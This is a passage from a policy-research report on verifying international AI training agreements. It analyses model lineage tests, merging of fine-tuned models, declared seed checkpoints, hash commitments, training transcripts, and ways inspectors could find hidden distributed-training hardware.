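Public base models are the main reason to doubt the argument's fifth premise, that common ancestry indicates coordination. Two developers who have never heard of each other can start from the same public model and end up with models that match on every independence test. A third party can then average those models without either developer knowing.

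### How many models share a public ancestor

In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models on its site that derive from Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Constellation Research. That was 4.7 times the figure for Meta's Llama models, which puts Llama at about 32,000. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives.

Other counts for Qwen vary widely. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports Alibaba's own claim of more than 300,000. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that, in mid-2025, more than 113,000 models used Qwen as a base and more than 200,000 carried a Qwen tag. The narrower count is closer to what an inspector needs. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats a model as derived only if it takes another model's weights, not if it merely uses the same architecture or code.

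Even the narrower counts depend on how developers label their own models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these labels to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. It found 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, and about 120 million pairs of models fine-tuned from the same parent. Some of those pairs must come from one developer who published several versions, but there is no reason to think that most of them reflect a joint plan.

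New models are also concentrated in a few families. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) attribute 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 to Qwen and 11% to Meta, excluding repackaged copies and models with five or fewer downloads. Two new derivatives picked at random would therefore both come from Qwen about 48% of the time. They wouldn't necessarily match on an independence test, because Qwen includes more than 460 open models, which need not all descend from one another.

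### Merging the work of strangers

In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged models that other people had published for their own purposes. They started from four public models with 3 to 8 billion weights, two Llama and two Qwen3, and collected 12 fine-tuned versions of each. For three of the four, every version came from a different Hugging Face account. Judging by the account names, the makers of the Llama 3.1 8B versions included a Harvard laboratory, a university group in Tokyo and a project on financial AI.

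For each public model, the researchers drew 15 random groups of two, four, six, eight and ten versions, plus the full set of 12. They merged every group by six methods and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. The simplest method, Task Arithmetic, subtracts the public model's weights W₀ from each version and adds the changes back together:

W_merged = W₀ + λ[(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₀) + … + (W_n − W₀)]

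If λ is 1/n, this is the plain average of the *n* versions. Hitit and colleagues give λ as 1, but describe the method as effectively averaging the changes. The table shows the method's results averaged over the four public models, which had a mean accuracy of 55.3%.

| Versions merged | Share that beat the public model | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.11 |
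| 2 | 49% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 |

Most individual versions were worse than the model they came from, but every merge of six or more was better. For three of the four public models, the merge of all 12 also beat the best single version. More elaborate merging methods did no better. With 12 versions, TIES gained only 0.13 points, and two methods that moved the weights much further from the public model lost 2.4 and 5.4 points.

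A working merge is therefore poor evidence that the developers of the parent models knew each other. But a gain of one percentage point from merging 12 models would hardly help anyone replace a large training run. Hitit and colleagues suggest that developers could gain more by fine-tuning their models to have complementary skills before merging them. A merge that greatly outperformed all its parents might then be evidence of planning, although nobody has measured how often this happens by chance when the developers have no connection.

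### What a match does to the odds

How much a match should raise an inspector's suspicion depends on how often unconnected developers' models match. Let *c* be the share of inspected pairs that are coordinated, *s* the share of coordinated pairs that match, and *u* the share of uncoordinated pairs that match. The probability that a matching pair is coordinated is

cs / (cs + (1 − c)u)

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 Llama-architecture models and found that 69 of the 210 pairs, or 32.9%, were related, which gives one value for *u*. If 1% of inspected pairs are coordinated, every coordinated pair matches, and uncoordinated pairs match at this rate, then 10,000 pairs would include 100 coordinated matches and 3,253 uncoordinated ones. A match would therefore raise the probability of coordination from 1% to only about 3%.

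A smaller p-value would not help, because the models in the 3,253 pairs really do have a common ancestor. An inspector could be certain of the ancestry and still be wrong about the coordination in 97 cases out of 100.

A shared ancestor is much stronger evidence of coordination if it is a checkpoint that no outsider could normally have obtained. If unconnected developers share such an ancestor in 0.1% of pairs, perhaps because of a leak, only about 10 of the 9,900 uncoordinated pairs match, and the probability that a matching pair is coordinated is 91%.

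| Which uncoordinated pairs match | Rate | Matches among 9,900 | Probability of coordination after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related pairs in the 21-model test set | 32.9% (measured) | 3,253 | 3% |
| Siblings among fine-tuned models on Hugging Face | 0.66% (calculated) | 65 | 61% |
| Pairs with a private common ancestor | 0.1% (assumed) | 10 | 91% |

The middle row uses Laufer and colleagues' counts of siblings and fine-tuned models. Its rate is low because the models include image and speech systems, most of which are unrelated to each other. An inspector who picked pairs at random from such a mixed collection would also find that far fewer than 1% were coordinated. If one pair in 100,000 were coordinated, a match would raise the probability of coordination to only 0.15%. Zhu and colleagues' set has the opposite bias because they deliberately chose models with the same architecture,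 including several families of related models.

The 91% depends heavily on both assumptions. If leaks and licences gave unconnected developers a common private ancestor in 1% of pairs instead of 0.1%, the probability would fall to 50%. It would also fall to 50% if that rate stayed at 0.1% but only one inspected pair in 1,000 were coordinated. No one has a good estimate of either number, so inspectors should treat a private match as a strong reason to investigate, not as proof.

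### Telling a private ancestor from a public one

An inspector would start by comparing the two models with known public models. If one of these is closely related to both, it may explain the match. If none is, the ancestor may be private, or it may be a public model missing from the inspector's collection. Lambert and Brand note that developers also distribute models through platforms such as ModelScope.

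Dates can help show coordination. If a developer began training a branch before the ancestor's public release, someone must have supplied the weights early. Training logs and cloud records could establish when training began, but the weights carry no reliable date.

Models that share a public ancestor can also share a secret one. Suppose a developer downloads a public base model, trains it further in secret, and only then copies it into two branches. Both branches descend from the public model, so an inspector using an ordinary test would find an innocent explanation for their common ancestry. But they also share the secret stage of training, which should make their changes from the public model similar.

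The geometry that Li and colleagues use in *Witness Overlap* suggests how to look for this. Subtract the public model's weights from both branches and calculate the cosine similarity between what remains. If the secret stage moved the weights a distance *m*, each branch then moved a distance *b*, and all these movements were in unrelated directions, the cosine is

m² / (m² + b²)

For example, let the public model be at (0, 0, 0), the secret checkpoint at (3, 0, 0) and the branches at (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4). The cosine between the branches' displacements from the public model is 9/25, or 0.36. Without a secret stage, it would be close to zero. The fine-tuned siblings in *Witness Overlap* averaged 0.02. If the secret stage moved the weights only a tenth as far as each branch did, the cosine would be about 0.01, too small to notice.

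Nobody appears to have tested this extension of their method, and it could raise false alarms. Two developers who train on similar text may change a model in similar ways. The inspector also has to subtract the right public model. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) found that in a family of 143 models descended from Qwen 2.5-7B, Qwen's own instruction-tuned version had the most lineage connections. Two unrelated developers who started from that version would share all of its changes from the original, which would look like a secret stage to an inspector who subtracted only the original.

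Developers may share even a truly private ancestor without having coordinated their training. Its owner may have licensed it to several customers, whom the contracts should name, or someone may have leaked it. A leak can quickly make the evidence less useful, as happened with Miqu, a leaked Mistral model that Zhu and colleagues traced to Llama 2. A descendant of Miqu would have suggested access through Mistral or one of its partners until the leak made it possible for anyone to make one.

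Shared ancestry can also result from theft. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a thief who takes a private model and releases a fine-tuned or pruned version of it. The thief's model would match the owner's other models, even though the owner was the victim. The paper also considers false claims, in which someone presents a close relative of a model, such as its grandparent, as its parent to take credit. An inspector who acts on a rival's complaint would face the same risk of a false claim, and would need evidence of who held which file and when.

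Developers who want to hide a joint project have a good reason to start from a public base model. If a strong enough one is available, they lose little by using it, and inspectors who trace their models back to it will find only an ancestor shared with thousands of unconnected developers. A shared private ancestor is the best evidence of coordination, but developers who are careful to avoid detection are the least likely to use one.

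### Owners, data and merges

If one developer holds both branches, an inspector doesn't need to prove that two parties coordinated. Company registers, payments and cloud accounts could show common ownership. Hugging Face accounts are poor evidence of it, because one developer can open several and one account can repackage other people's work. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune copies, is the third-largest source of derivatives in the count that Constellation Research quotes. Common ownership doesn't show that the developer meant to merge the branches. Hitit and colleagues point out that organisations often accumulate dozens of fine-tuned checkpoints for different purposes. The inspector would still have to decide whether the branches were separate products, abandoned experiments or parts of one training effort.

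If two developers hold the branches, the overlap in their training data may reveal more about coordination than the common ancestor does. Suppose a public collection of text comes in 100 numbered parts, and each developer trained on 50 of them. If both had chosen at random, they would have about 25 parts in common. The chance of having none in common would be about one in 10^29, so a perfect division would almost certainly not be the result of chance.

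A division of training data between developers need not come from a joint training run. Two companies that specialise in medicine and law will use different texts, and a data supplier may have sold each customer exclusive rights to part of a collection. A division by subject is therefore weaker evidence of joint training than an arbitrary one, such as odd-numbered parts for one developer and even-numbered parts for the other. Inspectors would need training records to see how the data was divided, and could check those records with Kuditipudi and colleagues' test of training order. Finding no division would not rule out joint training, since the branches in *Trajectory Soup* trained on the same data and still improved when averaged.

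Evidence about training data could make a match on a public ancestor more informative. If an arbitrary division of one data collection is 100 times as common among coordinated pairs as among other matching pairs, which is again an assumption, finding one would raise the probability of coordination from 3% to about 75%.

A merge shows that somebody combined the parent models. Laufer and colleagues found merges to be considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative, so one would be worth a closer look. But Hitit and colleagues produced hundreds of merges from strangers' models, so whether a merge indicates coordination depends on who made it and how they got the parents. If both parents were public at the time, anyone could have made it. If one parent had never left its developer's servers, whoever made the merge must have had inside access, through cooperation, a licence or theft. Access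 logs and messages between the developers could help to distinguish these cases.

### When the test finds no match

A negative test for common ancestry does not rule out coordination. Two developers can run models with no common ancestor as an ensemble or distil them into a new one, and others may alter their weights to hide shared ancestry from the test.

If only half of coordinated pairs have a detectable common ancestor and the other assumptions from the first calculation hold, 50 coordinated and 6,647 uncoordinated pairs out of the 10,000 show no match. The probability that a pair with no match is coordinated is about 0.75%, compared with 1% before the test, so the inspector learns very little. A match on a private ancestor would still raise the probability to about 83%.

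If a test reliably shows that two large language models have no common ancestor, their developers probably can't make a good model by averaging them, at least with current alignment methods. But developers who know that inspectors use this test can switch to ways of coordinating that leave no trace in the weights. The test would then detect a smaller share of coordinated pairs, and a negative result would be even weaker evidence against coordination.

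## Declaring and checking a seed checkpoint under an agreement

An agreement could require developers to declare their models' ancestors before any suspicion arises. If every declaration were true and complete, inspectors could read the records to see which runs shared a seed checkpoint, without any statistical test. In practice, they would also need ways to catch false declarations and find undeclared models.

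### What developers would declare

For each model above a reporting threshold, a developer could declare:

- a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from a file) of the initial weights, with the random seed behind them
- a hash of every checkpoint that the developer copied into branches
- the parent of each model or, for a merge, all the parents and the share of each
- the computation spent on each stretch of training

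The earlier example of a seed checkpoint with ten branches would produce these entries.

| Declared item | Parent | Computation since the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | None | None |
| Seed checkpoint | Initial weights | 9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Branches 1 to 10 | Seed checkpoint | 9 × 10^22 FLOP each |
| Merged model | Branches 1 to 10, one-tenth each | Almost none |

An inspector can follow the parents back to the initial weights and count each stretch of training once, which gives the total of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP calculated earlier.

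Declarations need a shorter format when training synchronises often. At INTELLECT-1's interval of 38 minutes, a 60-day run would produce about 2,270 common ancestors. The developer could declare them together as one run, listing the sites and giving one hash per day. A developer who starts from a public base model could name the model and give the hash of the downloaded file, which anyone with the same file can check.

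### What a hash commitment proves

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the weights, or to find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore deposit the hash with inspectors and keep the weights secret. If the developer later has to show the file, inspectors calculate its hash and compare it with the deposited one.

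A matching hash proves that the developer had settled on exactly this file by the date of the deposit. Weights don't carry a reliable date, so the deposit provides one. It could also reveal that a developer was using a public base model before its release.

A seed checkpoint's hash doesn't show whether training produced the file, how much computation went into it, or whether the developer has other checkpoints. A file of random numbers would have an equally convincing hash. Inspectors also can't use hashes to look for related models, because two branches that differ in one weight have unrelated hashes. If two declarations contain the same hash for a seed checkpoint, the runs share that checkpoint, but runs with different hashes may still be closely related.

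Developers can also commit to a large file in pieces. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests using a Merkle tree for training data, so that a developer has to reveal only the part under inspection. The developer hashes each piece, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains.

The same method would work for weights. In a model with 32 layers, the developer could reveal one layer and five other hashes, which inspectors could use to recalculate the final hash. Zhu and colleagues found strong matches even from single layers, so inspectors could choose one layer at random after the deposit and check it without seeing the other 31. They would also have to confirm that the deposited model is the one the developer uses, for example by comparing its answers with those of the deployed system.

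### Training transcripts

To show that training produced a checkpoint, a developer needs more detailed records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that developers keep a transcript of each run, containing the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints. AI chips would also save the weights held in their memory at random moments and record a hash of them. If the moments were predictable, a developer could load false weights just beforehand. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to produce the weights behind it and a transcript showing how training produced them.

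Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors would repeat only selected stretches. They start from one declared checkpoint, train on the declared data and compare the result with the next declared checkpoint. Small numerical differences between chips prevent an exact match. Choi and colleagues therefore measure the discrepancy relative to how far the weights moved:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)]

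Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the declared checkpoints, Ŵᵢ is the inspectors' result, and ‖·‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. If Wᵢ and Ŵᵢ are each a distance of 10 from Wᵢ₋₁ and 0.2 from each other, the error is 2%.

Shavit noticed that a developer could report one long run as many short ones, each "initialized" where the last one ended. He proposes that every run start from weights that a known random number generator produces from a short seed, so that inspectors can generate the same weights themselves.

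Requiring training transcripts to go back to random weights would achieve much of what declaring an ancestor would for split training. A branch could not count as a fresh run, because its transcript would have to include the seed checkpoint and the training that produced it. The transcripts of ten branches would all contain that checkpoint, with the same hash, so inspectors would know to add up the branches' computation. Developers who fine-tune public models would need an exception, since they don't have the publisher's transcript.

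The rule would also make random inspections of chips more useful. If a project leaves snapshots on 4% of an owner's chips, inspecting 57 chips at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one snapshot. Splitting the project into ten branches hardly changes the 4%, because the total work stays about the same. But a snapshot from one branch looks harmless unless its transcript shows the connection to the others.

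Because several owners might each contribute a few chips to a joint run, Shavit suggests sampling the world's chips as if they had a single owner. With 10 million chips worldwide, catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. He estimates that 232 inspectors could do this; the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. Catching smaller runs would take many more inspectors.

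### Proofs of training data

Choi and colleagues tie the initial weights to the training data. Let d₁ to d_a be the training examples, H a hash function and r a number that the developer chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The random seed is

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r)

where ∘ means joining the pieces end to end. Public random number generators turn *s* into both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one example changes everything that follows. A developer therefore can't choose initial weights that lie conveniently close to a finished model, or design examples that steer the weights towards it. When new data arrive during a run, the developer calculates a new seed for their order and continues from the current weights. A branch would fit this format.

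The scheme would make a lineage test more informative by ruling out a shared random initialization as an innocent explanation for a match. Two runs that developers honestly declare as separate, with different data or different values of *r*, should start from unrelated random weights.

A developer could try one random seed after another until honest training on false data happened to end at the right model. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take an impractical number of attempts, because the same symmetry that makes averaging two independent networks fail also gives training an enormous number of equivalent but distant end points.

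Choi and colleagues check the middle of a run with little computation by using models' memory of recent training examples, as Kuditipudi and colleagues' test of training order does. Their memorisation score for an example is the mean loss on held-out text minus the loss on that example, so losses of 3.2 and 3.1 give a score of 0.1. In an honestly reported run, a stretch of data should have its highest average score at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on it. Checking 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% of the original training computation, not counting any stretches that inspectors re-run.

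This check can expose a hidden ancestor. In one simulated fraud, Choi and colleagues joined the early checkpoints of one GPT-2 run to the later checkpoints of another, whose early training they kept secret. The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints had not memorised the data declared for the training before it. Adding artificial checkpoints along the straight line between the two runs made the jump smaller, but these had not memorised the data they were supposedly trained on.

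An honest merge would set off the same alarms, because averaging also changes the weights without training. An agreement would therefore need a separate kind of entry for merges. Inspectors could check these entries more precisely than they could check training. They would average the declared parents in the declared proportions and check that the result matches the merged model, apart from small rounding differences.

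The method has large gaps. Memorisation scores can't reveal training on additional, undeclared data. Re-running a stretch of training can, but inspectors would probably miss a modest addition made in only a few stretches. The scheme also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the developer can't hash those attempts before the model makes them. Choi and colleagues tested models with up to a billion weights and describe their work as a first proposal without proven guarantees.

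### Where a lineage test adds something

If two developers declare separate runs, each from its own random weights, but the independence test finds a match far beyond chance, at least one declaration must be false or incomplete. Inspectors can learn this without seeing training data or repeating any training. A match does not prove wrongdoing if both developers declared the same public ancestor.

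A mismatch between a model and its declared parent can also expose a false declaration. The developer may have named the wrong file, altered the weights or trained a new model on the parent's outputs. Inspectors could then ask the developer to explain the mismatch.

Comparing two finished branches could reveal their common origin wherever in the transcript a developer hid the jump to a secret seed checkpoint. By contrast, if the transcript has 100 stretches and one conceals the jump, re-running five at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Choi and colleagues' other checks would often point to the suspicious stretch, but a developer might find a way around them.

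The test also takes little compute. For two models the size of Llama 3.1 8B, scoring all pairs of units and matching them in 32 layers takes roughly 1.5 × 10^14 operations. Re-running 1% of a 10^24 FLOP training run takes 10^22 FLOP, enough for more than 60 million such comparisons. Inspectors could also use the test on models that have no transcript, such as those developers trained before the agreement or those investigators seized.

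But the test can't replace the transcript, because it doesn't measure how much computation went into a model or how long the shared stage lasted. It also can't show that a developer has declared everything.

### Comparing weights that nobody wants to share

The argument's fourth premise, that inspectors can get at the weights, is harder to satisfy for a comparison than for an ordinary audit, because two developers have to make their weights available, and they may be competitors or work for rival states. Encrypting the weights in storage doesn't remove the problem, because verifiers would have to decrypt them to compare them, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out for a similar check of training records. That paper suggests that the organisation overseeing the data do this in secret or use third parties with a legal duty of secrecy. Such a duty might satisfy two companies in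 one country, but probably not two rival states.

Shavit proposes a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. Inspectors could adapt his procedure to compare two models:

1. Both developers deposit hashes of their models before they know which pairs inspectors will compare.
2. They bring the weights into the facility in encrypted form.
3. The facility decrypts the files and checks them against the hashes.
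4. It runs a test program that both sides have examined.
5. An agreed result leaves the facility, and the operators erase everything else.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list small trusted clusters among the things that still need to be researched and built. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful. They think states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and their plan includes a data centre that all sides have verified. A facility used only for lineage tests could be much smaller, because it would not have to repeat any training.

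A developer may not want a rival to know which model it started from, but a rival who could submit any number of candidates might find out by trial and error, even if each answer were only yes or no. The agreement would therefore have to restrict who can request comparisons and for what purposes.

With *n* models, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare.

| Models | Pairs | Computation | False alarms at a limit of 0.01 |
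|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 7 × 10^15 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 7 × 10^17 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 7 × 10^19 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 7 × 10^21 | 500,000 |

The table assumes that each model has 8 billion weights, and its false-alarm figures assume that no two models are related. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, which would mean at most 4,950 pairs. Comparing every pair among even 10,000 models would take less computation than the draft agreement's reporting threshold for a single run. The exact test allows stricter limits, which would practically eliminate the false alarms. Negotiating access to thousands of models would be much harder than running the comparisons.

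Inspectors could save work by grouping related models into families. If 1,000 models fell into 50 families, inspectors could compare a new model with one member of each family, making 50 comparisons instead of 1,000. They might miss a relationship if the chosen member had changed too much, so the oldest available checkpoint would be the best choice.

None of this helps with a model that its developer never declared and inspectors never found. If inspectors find five of ten branches, they can test 10 of the 45 pairs. If they find only one, they have no pair to test and can only compare that branch with declared models and known public ones.

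### Merging and lineage in the main proposals

The main verification proposals take split training seriously but say little about merging.

| Source | Split training | Checks on declared training | Merging or lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could share a run, so smaller sites may need monitoring | Registry of chip activity and partial re-running | Executive summary mentions neither |
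| Baker and colleagues | States should look for large, decentralised collections of chips | Checks that models "were generated as claimed" | Summary mentions neither |
| Harack and colleagues | Assumed to work with minimal loss of efficiency | Verification hardware and a mutually verified data centre | Other mechanisms include a model registry and fingerprint attestation |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Low-bandwidth training makes thresholds harder to maintain | Four of eight proposals include proof of training, and three include re-running | No mention of either |

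Declarations of ancestry would require little addition to these plans. Baker and colleagues want to verify how a model was made, and its parent is part of that history. Harack and colleagues' model registry would be a natural place to record the parent.

Under Scher and Thiergart's accounting method, a data centre accounts for what its chips did and shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Ten declared branches could all pass this check if inspectors didn't know that the branches had the same parent.

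One of Scher and Thiergart's preferred measures is to restrict the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips, leaving enough for a model to answer questions but too little for efficient distributed training. This would hinder sites that synchronise throughout a run, but it would do little against branches, which need to send their weights only once, at the end.

### Finding the hardware that a lineage test cannot

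In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold while using hardware that falls below every proposed monitoring threshold. He rates six countermeasures by how well they would work if governments adopted them.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state actors | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
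|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration based on chip memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman, who analyses sites that synchronise over the internet, recommends the last four. The case against the first two is even stronger for branches that exchange nothing until the end, because those branches would produce almost no traffic to limit or monitor.

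The chip registry looks most useful for finding undeclared branches, because it tracks chips regardless of what they are running. Split training also tends to need more chips than a single run for the same result, so more would have to be hidden. But many chips already in use can't report their location. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

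Satellites are unlikely to close that gap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s usually has distinctive cooling equipment, while one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container and looks ordinary from outside. They conclude that as the computation needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden hardware will fail before the other parts of an agreement do.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires registration only above the computing speed of 16 H100s. Rahman would add a memory limit, also set at the level of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes this change and says that it would nearly double an evader's costs. Rahman's paper gives a cost increase of roughly 50% for a model of 10^25 FLOP, with about five times as many sites.

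The memory limit might hinder separate branches more than synchronised training. Sites that communicate constantly can divide one large model between them, but an isolated branch has to fit the whole model on its own hardware. The developer would have to train a smaller model or register the site. The limit would not help inspectors find a site whose owner ignored it, although using more sites would mean more purchases and more people who might disclose them.

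Whistleblowers could reveal things that sensors can't detect, such as a plan to merge models that are still training separately. Rahman's example to follow is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. He expects such programmes to work poorly against states, whose staff are harder to reach and protect. Ordinary financial investigation might help with both states and other actors, since purchases of many small clusters can add up to a conspicuous sum.

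Once inspectors have found a site, the lineage test becomes useful again. Rahman warns that a regulator might not be able to prove that a site belongs to a larger training operation, and MIRI notes that the operator could deny it. If inspectors recovered weights from two supposedly unconnected sites, a match that no public model explained would be strong evidence against that denial. Inspectors would have to reach the sites before the operators deleted the files. Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across a suspected network because some distributed runs can continue after losing a site. Coordination would also give inspectors a better chance of recovering two sets of weights.
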